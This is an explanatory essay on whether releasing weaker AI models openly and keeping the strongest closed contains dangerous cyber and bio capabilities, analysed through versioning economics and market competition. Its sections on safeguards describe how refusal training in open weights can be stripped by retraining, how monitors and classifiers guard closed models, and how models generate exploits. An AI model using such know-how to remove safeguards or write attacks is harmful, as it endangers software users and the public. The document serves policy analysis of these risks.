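# Whether releasing weaker AI models openly and keeping the strongest closed contains dangerous capabilities

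## What is released openly, what is kept closed, and which capabilities are dangerous

Many AI developers let anyone download a weaker model but keep a stronger one on their own servers and sell access to it, a practice called capability-tiered release. They have commercial reasons for this, and some also cite security. The security argument is that keeping the strongest model closed also contains the abilities that could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. How well this works depends on what else people can download and what they can do to a model once they have it.

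On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for free download, while selling access to two stronger or comparable models, o3 and o4-mini, that it kept closed. According to *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger open model runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 GB, about what a decent laptop has. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can run it offline, use it on confidential records without sending them off the premises, retrain it, and sell products built on it. Users of o3 can't download the model, so they send text over the internet to OpenAI's computers and get an answer back. OpenAI's hosted models did offer features that gpt-oss lacked, such as handling images.

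The open model, gpt-oss-120b, was slightly weaker than o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it scored 62.4% on a test of fixing bugs in real software, while o3 scored 69.1%. On a set of expert-level questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 19.0% and o3 scored 24.9%.

### Weights, training and access

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and computes what should come next, one fragment at a time. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what the function does. The model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights. They fit in a file of about 61 gigabytes, small enough for a cheap memory stick, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

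An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights. In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserved the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can rebuild the model and study how it was made. Few developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full data recipe. The weights alone are still enough to run and modify the model, which is what matters for misuse.

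The weights get their values in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer starts with random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly to make the model better at predicting the next fragment of text, across trillions of fragments. Most of a model's general knowledge comes from this stage, which takes a lot of computing. Pretraining gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about 240 years on one chip.

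Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. During post-training, the model learned to reason at length, search the web, run code, and refuse harmful requests.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples or tasks. Anyone with the weights can do it, and somebody else has already paid for the pretraining. Developers often encourage it. When Meta released its open model Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it came with software support for fine-tuning on examples and for reinforcement learning, according to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), an announcement from the project behind PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training models.

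People use a closed model through an app, or through an interface called an API that lets their own programs send it requests. Every request passes through machines that the developer controls, and most of the protection around a closed model depends on this.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A developer can build several layers of safeguards around a closed model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes those for Astra, which the company was preparing to release in September 2026. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests with requests designed to get past the refusals, it refused 91.5%, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still get through, OpenAI also runs classifiers, which are programs that look for signs of misuse, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Another monitor checks the model's reasoning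 and actions and can halt a task midway. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers at first.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, only the first of those layers goes with them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and account bans all require control over who can access the model. A company that hosts an open model can add its own filters, but users can avoid them by running the model elsewhere.

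Refusal training is stored in a model's weights, so it remains when the weights are published, but anyone who downloads them can alter them. AISI considers such training often easy to reverse, and found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two of the leading open models of 2026. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warned in 2024 that direct access to weights lets people remove safety features. By 2026, models altered this way were common enough for public radio to cover, in WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. OpenAI also removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training text before pretraining, which leaves a gap in what the model knows instead of only training it to refuse.

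A developer also cannot take back an open release. Meta offered Muse Spark Open through four download platforms, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). If all four deleted it, existing copies would still work, and their owners could share them. A developer that finds a weakness can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. OpenAI acknowledged in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could retrain the models for harm, and that the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open models, makes the same point about open releases in general.

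Licences are the only remaining control, and a weak one. Lambert notes that several firms' licences forbid certain uses, that the terms of Google's early Gemma models let Google restrict use remotely, and that courts have tested little of this. A licence may restrain a company with a legal department, but it will do little to stop someone planning a crime.

Users also value this permanence. AISI lists it as a benefit of open models, because people can rely on a model that no provider can change or discontinue. But it raises the standard for deciding to release one. A firm can watch how people use a closed model and correct its mistakes. It cannot take back published weights, so before releasing them it has to judge what other people might later turn the model into with better tools and more training.

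### Hazard domains and capability thresholds

The dangerous capabilities considered here are in cyberattack, biology and chemistry. Developers single out these fields in their safety frameworks, which are published rules for how a firm tests its models and what it must do when one becomes dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one category for biology and chemistry, another for cybersecurity, and a third for AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

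All of the abilities in question also have good uses. Skill at finding software flaws helps people repair software as well as attack it, and laboratory knowledge serves medicine. So a framework has to define how much ability is too much, rather than just forbid the subject. It can do this with a capability threshold, which is a written description of an ability that changes the developer's obligations once a model has it. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical.

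| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with equipment attached, completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without a person |
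| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal alone |

The biology row ties the High level to a fixed date, 2021, so the bar does not rise as newer AI models make more help available to everyone.

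Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High or lower. The decision was based partly on Astra's score of 100% on a public test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found ways into both.

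The developer therefore judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI writes the definitions and runs most of the tests, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects it. Other firms set different thresholds. Meta reported that Muse Spark Open met the release requirements of Meta's own framework, but this is not evidence of where the model would fall on OpenAI's scale. A hazard threshold, whatever a company calls it, is any fixed level of capability at which a model gives real help towards serious harm.

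### Staying behind and staying below

People who say that releasing only weaker models openly contains dangerous capabilities may mean that open models stay behind closed ones (the relative claim) or that they stay below a hazard threshold (the absolute claim). The two are easy to confuse, and evidence for the relative claim is often no evidence for the absolute one.

Suppose closed models reach some hazard threshold at date *T*, and open models reach any given level of capability a time *L* after closed ones do. Open models then cross the threshold at *T* + *L*. The relative claim is that *L* stays above zero, and the absolute claim, on any particular day, is that *T* + *L* has not yet come. If closed models keep improving and *L* is only months (AISI put it at four to seven months for cyber skills in mid-2026), the relative claim can stay true indefinitely even though the absolute claim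 becomes false soon after *T*.

The gap between a company's open and closed models can also be small when neither is dangerous. Something close to this happened in August 2025. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI staff trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a well-equipped attacker might get out of it. The resulting model was still less capable than o3, which was itself below the High level for biology. The gap between the two models was small, but it mattered little for biological risk because neither had reached that threshold.

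A year later the position looked different. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, trailed the best closed models in cyber capability by six to seven months in October 2026. It also reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that had not yet reached users. These exploits do not by themselves put GLM-5.3 at OpenAI's High level, but they do mean that its lag behind closed models is a poor measure of whether it is dangerous.

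### One firm's split and the market's

A company's most advanced model can become openly available within months. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta promised in August 2026 to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. On 12 October Meta released a stronger series through an API, and its *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents that series as the company's most capable. Three days later Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open, a free download that runs on a pair of high-end desktop computers.

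Alexandr Wang, who speaks for Meta on its models, said the firm generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). This describes the order of release but not how long a model stays closed. On the day Muse Wonder appeared, Meta had not said whether it would ever publish the model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

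The market as a whole has a split that looks similar, but nobody planned it. In the ranking of models that Mozilla reproduced for 1 September 2026, the top four were closed and the next four open. The open and closed models often come from different firms. The open models that AISI identified as likely leaders in cyber skills came from two Chinese firms, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and AISI compared them with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not add much to the biological capabilities already openly available, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to matching even the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI's staff had trained for harm.

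Containment depends on the split between open and closed models across the whole market, not within any one firm, because an attacker can use any firm's model. Since no release can be undone, every openly released model stays available, and the best of them can only get better. A firm that keeps its strongest model closed withholds only what that model would have added, and another firm can still raise the level for everyone by releasing a better model than those already open.

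A developer can guard its own weights and watch its own service, but it has no power over a competitor's research or over what strangers do with a model that is already public. A capability that only closed models have can become open by four routes:

- Another developer reaches the same level through its own work and publishes the result.
- Someone trains an open model on the outputs of a closed one, a method called distillation, which Meta used on its own closed Muse Spark to make a family of small open models.
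- Someone takes an open model and trains it further in the skill it lacks, as OpenAI's staff tried to do with gpt-oss.
- The weights of a closed model leak or a thief copies them, which is one reason OpenAI's framework demands security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse, for any model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity.

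## Why a firm sells its best model and gives away a weaker one

Firms in many industries sell a good version and a poor version of the same product, and economists worked out why long before language models existed. Their theory explains much of what a developer does when it releases one model openly and charges for a better one. It also explains how the developer decides how weak to make the free model, a decision that has little to do with safety.

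### Good and poor versions of one product

Information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy, so selling it is risky. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Versioning*, give the example of telephone directories on CD. The phone company Nynex issued the first one, for New York, in 1986 and charged $10,000 a copy. One of its executives left to found a competitor, paid typists in Beijing to copy every listing in the United States, and sold the discs for hundreds of dollars each. More firms then published the same listings, and soon shops were selling them for a few dollars. Once several sellers offer the same information, its price falls towards the cost of making another copy, which is close to nothing.

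Training a model costs a great deal of money, but the result is a file, and anyone who has the file can buy the computing to run it from someone other than the developer. To earn back the cost of training, a developer needs to offer something that customers can't get elsewhere for the price of the computing alone.

Shapiro and Varian advise sellers to charge each customer what the information is worth to that customer. Sellers rarely know that value, so they offer several versions at different prices and let customers choose, a practice called versioning. Publishers release their versions at different times, so readers who can't wait buy the hardback and the others buy the paperback months later. One financial service of the 1990s charged $50 a month for live share prices and $8.95 for prices twenty minutes old. Meta followed the publishers' pattern with Muse Spark 1.2.

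A firm that offers a cheap version risks losing keen customers to it. In notes to their book *Information Rules*, Shapiro and Varian work through a case with 40 impatient customers and 60 patient ones. The impatient customers would pay $100 for immediate information and $40 for the same information delayed, while the patient ones would pay $50 and $30. A seller with only the immediate version does best by charging everyone $50, which brings in $5,000. Suppose the seller adds a delayed version at $30. Impatient customers value it at $40, so they would gain $10 by buying it, and they will choose the immediate version only if they gain at least as much. The seller therefore can't charge more than $90 for the immediate version. At $90 and $30, the two versions together bring in $5,400.

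Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, had already shown how a seller can raise that ceiling. They studied a monopolist that knows how many customers of each kind exist but can't tell them apart when they buy. Its best policy is to make the cheap version worse than its buyers would like, even when they would cover the cost of a better one. A small cut in quality loses very little money on the cheap version but lets the monopolist charge noticeably more for the good one, because keen customers now have a poorer alternative. The best size of the cut depends on the mix of customers, and if few are budget customers, the monopolist may earn more by not serving them at all. Varian (1997), in *Versioning Information Goods*, quotes a nineteenth-century economist who saw French railways doing this. They left third-class carriages without roofs, though a roof cost little, so that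 passengers who could afford second class would pay for it.

Some manufacturers spend money to make a product worse. In 1990 IBM released a cheaper laser printer that printed five pages a minute instead of the standard model's ten. *PC Magazine* discovered that the two machines were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down (University of Groningen, *Damaged goods*, 2017). Deneckere and McAfee made the printer a standard example in *Damaged Goods* (1996), where they point out that the practice can leave everyone better off, including the people who buy the damaged version.

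McAfee's *Pricing Damaged Goods* (2007) shows that when two versions cost the same to make, selling the damaged one alongside the better one raises profit only if the damage removes a larger share of the value for keen customers than for the rest. In the example above, late information is worth 40% as much as immediate information to impatient customers and 60% as much to patient ones, so selling both versions raises profit. If all customers valued the worse version at the same fraction of the better one, the seller would earn more by offering only the better one. On McAfee's account, the ideal damaged product does the basic job but leaves out whatever the high-paying customers care about most.

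### The price of a closed model beside a free one

Suppose that a buyer values a model of quality *q* at 100*q* dollars a month, where *q* runs from 0, for a useless model, to 1, for the firm's best. The firm sells its best model at a price *p* and gives away an open model of quality *q*. The buyer gains 100 − *p* from the closed model and 100*q* from the open one, and so pays for the closed model only if 100 − *p* is at least 100*q*. The highest price the firm can charge is then

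*p* = 100(1 − *q*).

With no open model available, the firm can charge 100. An open model with *q* = 0.4 lowers that price to 60, and one with *q* = 0.7 lowers it to 30. If the free model is as good as the paid one, the price falls to zero, as it nearly did for the telephone directories. A rival's free model limits the price in the same way, but the firm can't control that model's *q*.

Actual prices don't fall this far, partly because someone has to pay for the computers that run an open model. If that costs *c* a month, the ceiling rises to 100(1 − *q*) + *c*. Mozilla found that the best open model of September 2026 was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60% as much.

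Buyers also don't value quality as evenly as the formula assumes. A model that can't finish a job may be worth nothing to someone who needs it done, even if it comes close. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) reports still paying for the most capable model even though open ones have improved, but adds that the cost of a task drops enormously once an open model can do it. According to Mozilla, open and closed models are both adequate for tasks of less than about eight hours, so a closed developer has to earn its premium on longer ones. The ceiling therefore applies to each task separately. It seems to be real, since *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that the use of open and closed models in one marketplace shifted with their relative prices and capabilities.

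### What a firm gains from giving a model away

So far the firm has no reason to release anything, since every improvement in the open model lowers the price of the closed one. Charging for the weaker model wouldn't help either. Every buyer in this example values it at the same fraction, *q*, of the best one, and McAfee found that in this case a second version never raises profit. *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* similarly finds that a weaker version is worth adding if, sold alone, it would win a larger share of the market than the stronger version would. Here the two shares would be equal. The firm's reason for releasing the free model must therefore be the benefit, *B*(*q*), that it gets from having many people use it.

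Software firms knew about this benefit well before AI. Wolfram Research once sold students a cheap version of its mathematics program, Mathematica, that calculated more slowly than the professional one. Slowing it down took extra programming, so the cheap version cost more to produce. But it brought in more users, and professors valued the professional version more because they could exchange files with their students. *Two-Sided Network Effects* bases a general theory of free products on this kind of effect, in which one group's use of a product makes a related product more valuable to another group.

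AI developers gain in several ways when people adopt their models. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges companies to run them on its cloud. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that other people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen by August 2026. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had to stop taking subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) notes that publishing the weights would let Kimi K3 spread on other companies' machines. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes how openness brought customers to Google's AI servers, and how Meta can treat advanced AI as a tool for its other businesses rather than a product to sell.

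Outsiders may also improve an open model at no cost to its owner. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, tracked about 6,400 language-model researchers on the code-sharing site GitHub after Meta made its LLaMA model available to researchers in February 2023. Their contributions rose 40 to 140%, depending on the method, relative to those of programmers working on other things. Habibi is cautious about the cause, since the whole field was growing fast that spring and some of the rise may have had other causes.

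A made-up benefit function, *B*(*q*) = 140*q* − 50*q*², illustrates how the firm balances adoption against price. The benefit grows with quality *q*, but more slowly as quality rises. All amounts are per paying customer and exclude the cost of running the closed model.

| Quality of the open model | Price of the closed model | Benefit from adoption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no release) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
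| 0.2 | 80 | 26 | 106 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 48 | 108 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 73.5 | 103.5 |
| 1 (best model released) | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The firm does best when *q* is 0.4. Below 0.4, a slightly better open model adds more through adoption than it takes off the closed model's price, and above 0.4 the price falls faster than the benefit grows. The best *q* is where *B*′(*q*), the extra benefit from a little more quality, equals 100. Here *B*′(*q*) is 140 − 100*q*, which equals 100 when *q* is 0.4. If adoption were worth more, so that *B*′(*q*) were 160 − 100*q*, the best *q* would be 0.6. A company that sells chips or cloud computing but not access to models has no closed model's price to protect, so it would gain by publishing the best model it could make.

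Firms' past choices have generally gone in the direction the pricing model predicts, though the evidence is correlational. Habibi compared 86 models by their scores on a general knowledge test. For every ten points (out of 100) by which a model beat the best open model of its day, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release it openly. Other things equal, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have many products that outside improvements can benefit, were about 21 points more likely to release a model openly than other for-profit developers.

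Even for the same model, the best degree of openness can depend on how strongly customers are tied to the developer. Xu and colleagues analyse a case in which customers gain experience with a developer's model but may later switch to a competitor. If that experience ties customers only weakly, the developer opens up fully and charges a high fee while it still has them. If the tie is strong enough to make them worth keeping, the developer becomes less open, because its published tools would also help them switch. If the tie is stronger still, it lowers the fee and opens up again, though not completely. Meta has made similar shifts. It published its Llama models through 2025, launched Muse Spark without the weights in April 2026, and was publishing weights again by October.

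### Open core

In software, giving away a basic product and charging for a fuller one is called open core. GitLab, which makes tools for managing code, has a free edition and sells another with features that large organisations want. MongoDB gives away its database and charges for extras such as audit logs, and for running the database for customers. Elastic built a similar business around its search engine, Elasticsearch.

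The weakness of open core is that someone else may make money from the free part. Cloud companies began to sell hosted versions of open-core programs without paying the firms that wrote them. In 2018 MongoDB changed its licence so that anyone selling the database as a service had to publish the code behind the whole service. Elastic also tightened its licence in 2021. Amazon, which had been selling hosted Elasticsearch, took the last version under the old licence and developed it into a separate product, OpenSearch. The new licence didn't apply to versions already released, and a new licence on a model wouldn't apply to weights already published.

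AI developers have begun to copy these terms. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate separately. In *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？*, an article for the Chinese trade site IT168, 李 (2026) compares this with what MongoDB and Elasticsearch did, and notes that DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 came out under a permissive licence with no such condition. The condition protects Moonshot's income from large hosts and wasn't written to stop misuse.

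A developer cannot remove a dangerous skill from a language model the way a software firm removes a feature from a cheaper version of its product. Varian advises firms to design a product for the top of the market, build it in separate modules, and then remove modules to make the cheaper versions. A database, for example, works without its audit log, which is a separate piece of code. Hahn gives a hardware example, Intel's 486SX, a processor with the mathematics unit switched off. A language model has no separate module for writing exploits, because its skills come out of the same training and share the same weights. A developer can omit image input, or train a smaller model that is worse at nearly everything. Some methods do aim to weaken only the dangerous skills, but they try to undo part of what the model has learned, which is very different from leaving out a file.

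Customers sometimes undo the damage, too. Sharp once sold a cheap DVD player that could play European discs, but hid the necessary button under the plastic cover of the remote control. McAfee describes how owners cut a hole in the cover to get the expensive player's features. Someone who has an open-weight model can access all of its weights, so they may similarly be able to recover a skill that the developer has only hidden.

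### Danger and the skills customers pay for

The firm's calculation does not include danger. The price of the closed model depends on what customers will pay, and *B*(*q*) depends on what adoption brings in. With the numbers above, the firm releases a model of quality 0.4 whether or not that model could help someone attack a power grid. If the hazard threshold is 0.3, the open model exceeds it even though the closed model is still comfortably better and can be sold on that basis.

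A constant gap helps only for a while, because the open model improves along with the closed one. If the firm always released a model 0.4 times as capable as its best, the open model would reach any given threshold once the closed one reached 2.5 times that level. The firm would never have a commercial reason to stop releasing models.

Habibi's data are weak evidence that firms have behaved this way. Once the comparison accounted for a model's lead over the best open alternative, its absolute score made almost no difference to whether the developer released it openly. A firm worried about danger would care about the absolute score. But the models came out before 2025, and few of them could have given an attacker serious help, so the result is a poor guide to what firms do when the danger is plain.

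The commercial gap can therefore limit danger only to the extent that dangerous skills improve along with the skills customers pay for. In cyberattacks, the two are closely linked. A programmer who fixes a bug has to understand how a large program behaves, find where it goes wrong, and write, run and correct code. Writing an exploit takes most of the same abilities. To produce working exploits for Firefox from security fixes, GLM-5.3 had to work out the original flaw from the change in the code, which software maintainers also do routinely. This evidence comes from only one browser, but it would be surprising if a model could become much better at repairing software without becoming better at attacking it.

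This connection helps containment because a firm that withholds its best coding model also withholds its best model for writing exploits. But coding is one of the main reasons developers adopt an open model, so a firm that wants adoption has to give away a good deal of coding ability. Lambert expects coding to be the one field where open models stay close behind closed ones, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works. If so, open models will also stay close behind at writing exploits.

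Customers pay for some qualities that matter little to an attacker. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores, which suits people who bring an assistant new problems all day. These customers will pay a lot to avoid failures. An attacker who needs one working exploit can let a less reliable model try many times and discard the failures, though this takes some extra computing. Shapiro and Varian list speed, convenience and technical support among the ways to make versions differ. A firm could protect its prices with those differences alone, even if its free model had every dangerous skill of the paid one.

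Few customers pay for detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, so the price difference between an open model and a closed one doesn't indicate how they compare on virology. The open model might be far behind on office work but just as good on virology. On the other hand, a firm loses little by leaving this knowledge out. OpenAI probably lost very few users by removing some hazardous biology from the training text of gpt-oss, though it could hardly have removed debugging, which many customers need.

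### Liability, reputation and regulation

A defender of the split can reply that the sum leaves out the firm's possible losses from misuse. If an open model helped someone shut down a hospital, its developer could face lawsuits, terrible publicity and new laws, and a prudent firm would consider these risks before release. Let *K*(*q*) be the amount the firm expects to lose in these ways. Its total becomes 100(1 − *q*) + *B*(*q*) − *K*(*q*), which now depends on the model's danger. If *K* grows by 10 for each whole unit of quality, the best *q* in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

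Even a small *K* can matter a good deal, because the total barely changes near the best *q* and the firm gives up little by moving slightly below it. If a heavy penalty begins at a threshold of 0.35, the firm loses only 0.125 per customer, out of 108, by stopping just short of it, so almost any real chance of a lawsuit would be reason enough to do so. If the threshold is 0.1, the firm would lose 4.5 per customer by staying below it, and would do so only if the expected penalty were larger than that.

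Some firms do act as if *K* were real. OpenAI's work on training gpt-oss for harm before its release brought in no revenue. Keeping the strongest model closed is much weaker evidence, since a firm would also do that for profit. Critics accused Anthropic, which sells closed models, of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026), writing for Anthropic, denied that it had ever sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Habibi's model predicts that a firm with a large lead may gain from holding back open competitors, which gives the critics' suspicion some theoretical support but doesn't show what Anthropic's motives were. It is hard to tell from outside whether a firm keeps a model closed for safety or for profit.

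The main weakness of the reply is that *K* covers only harm the firm expects to pay for. Many developers could not pay damages for what OpenAI calls severe harm, and once a firm is bankrupt, further harm costs it nothing. A court would also have to connect the harm to the model, which is hard when the model ran on an attacker's own computer and the developer has no record of its use. Liability is therefore weakest for open releases, which can't be withdrawn. Damage to a firm's reputation also depends on connecting the harm to its model, and concern for reputation can push firms towards openness. In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source groups publicly defended open weights, and a developer that withholds its weights may look greedy to the programmers it wants to attract.

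Regulation could do more, because a regulator can set rules before harm occurs instead of having to trace it afterwards, but the effect depends on what the rules reward. The European Union's AI Act exempts an open-source model from some duties unless the developer charges for it or the Act classes it as a systemic risk. Developers who openly release the most capable models therefore still have those duties. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats developers as adjusting their openness to such rules, for instance by offering partly open models that don't meet the legal definition. Rules also don't apply beyond a regulator's borders, and Interconnects argues that if the United States banned open models above a certain amount of training computation, a developer in another country would eventually release one anyway.

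The reply is therefore right about some firms and some dangers. A large company with valuable assets, a reputation to protect and regulators nearby has good reason to leave hazardous biology out of its open model, since it loses almost nothing by doing so. Exploit writing is harder to leave out, because the firm would also have to give up coding skill that attracts users. A small developer outside the reach of the same courts has less to lose from a lawsuit and more to gain from attention.

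## Rivals that release their best model openly

So far the firm has had no competition, and only its own free model has limited what it can charge. Suppose now that a rival publishes a model of quality 0.7 for nothing. A buyer will compare the closed model with the better of the two free ones, so if *r* is the quality of the rival's model, the highest price the firm can charge is

*p* = 100(1 − max(*q*, *r*)).

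When *r* is 0.7, that price is 30 for any *q* up to 0.7. The table uses the same benefit from adoption as before, *B*(*q*) = 140*q* − 50*q*², and all figures are again per paying customer.

| Quality of the firm's open model | Price with no rival | Price with the rival | Benefit from adoption | Total with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no release) | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 30 | 48 | 78 |
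| 0.7 | 30 | 30 | 73.5 | 103.5 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 1 (best model released) | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Holding the open model at 0.4 used to protect a price of 60. The rival has already brought the price down to 30, so holding back now only loses the firm adoption. The firm does best at exactly 0.7, because a stronger open model would lower the price further. Other firms therefore have no reason to keep their open models weaker than the best one on the market.

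The table overstates the benefit of releasing a weak model, since few people would adopt one of quality 0.4 when they could have one of 0.7 free. If everyone chose the best free model, a firm that published anything worse would gain no users. Two firms tied at 0.7 would share the benefit, about 37 each. If one moved up to 0.71, it would lose 1 on its closed price but gain the other's share, and the other could respond with 0.72. On these assumptions, the firms would keep releasing better models until one had nothing better left to publish.

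A floor also increases what the firm loses by being cautious. When the firm had no rival, stopping at 0.35 to stay below a hazard threshold cost it 0.125 per customer. With the rival's model on the market, stopping there costs about 31, so the firm will hold back only if it fears lawsuits or bad publicity far more. It can also argue, with some justification, that a second model of quality 0.7 gives attackers little they didn't already have.

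In practice, an open model can fall somewhat below this floor and still attract users. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and performance. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 but considers it good enough for many businesses. The floor is also lower for a model small enough for a laptop, because it competes mainly with other small models. But firms seem to watch each other closely. In October 2026, Mistral and the American start-up Reflection had announced scores for new open models but had not yet released the weights when Meta published those of a stronger model.

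### Why trailing firms open their flagships

A firm whose best model is only 0.7 as good as the leader's can't charge much for it. Suppose buyers value the leader's model at 100 and pay 30 for it. They gain 70, which is all the weaker model is worth to them, so the trailing firm would have to cut its price almost to zero to win any of them. It therefore gives up little revenue by releasing the weights for free, and it benefits from wider adoption. A free rival lowers the leader's price about as much as a very cheap one does. The difference matters much more for containment, because a cheap closed model still has its developer's safeguards around it.

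Real customers differ more than this, and trailing firms do make sales. Moonshot charges about $3 per million tokens (fragments of text) that a customer sends to Kimi K3 and $15 per million that the model generates, according to *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, a report from Tencent's technology news service. But Moonshot is short of computing power, which gives it another reason to release its models openly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Krywko interviewed, points to the American export controls that have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since 2022. Chan thinks the controls make openness more attractive to Chinese developers but don't fully explain their preference for it.

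Investors also give developers a reason to release their best model openly. Interconnects argues that Chinese developers need to be seen keeping pace with the leaders to raise money and win users, so they pay somewhat more attention to benchmark scores. Outsiders can check those scores if the flagship model is open.

Low prices have won these firms a lot of use. In July 2026, Chinese open models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. That ranking overstates their popularity, since most people who use Anthropic's Claude don't go through OpenRouter. Their models still put pressure on the leaders' prices. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

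Governments have their own reasons to encourage openness. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI. In Europe, Mistral presents its open flagship as a foundation for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that an organisation or country can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier. A buyer with that aim may choose a weaker model it can keep over a stronger one that an American company could switch off.

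### Why they may stop

The argument for giving away a flagship model fails once the model is good enough to sell. If the trailing firm overtook the leader with a model of quality 1.2, it could charge 20 for the difference in quality. Publishing the weights would lose it that income, so it would have a reason to keep the model closed.

Running out of money can also push a developer to stop releasing its best model openly. Interconnects expected Chinese open developers to be the first to have trouble raising funds, possibly before the end of 2026, with the effects on their models showing three to nine months later. A developer can also try to earn more from a model while keeping it open. Moonshot's licence already required large hosting companies to negotiate. It was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from Kimi K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s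 Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Those talks were at an early stage in August, but Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller platforms.

Such a royalty raises the cost of running an open model (*c* in the earlier formula), so open models push closed models' prices down less. 腾讯科技 noticed that several companies hosting Kimi K3 charged almost the same as Moonshot, although their costs must differ. It found no evidence that Moonshot had set their prices. Competition among hosts of a free model would normally push prices down towards the cost of computing, as it did with the telephone directories.

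If every trailing firm stopped releasing its models openly, the leaders' prices would recover as their models improved. A closed model of quality 1.4 could sell for 70 alongside an old open model of quality 0.7. But closing later flagships can only stop the quality of the best open model from rising, not lower it.

### Recent changes of course

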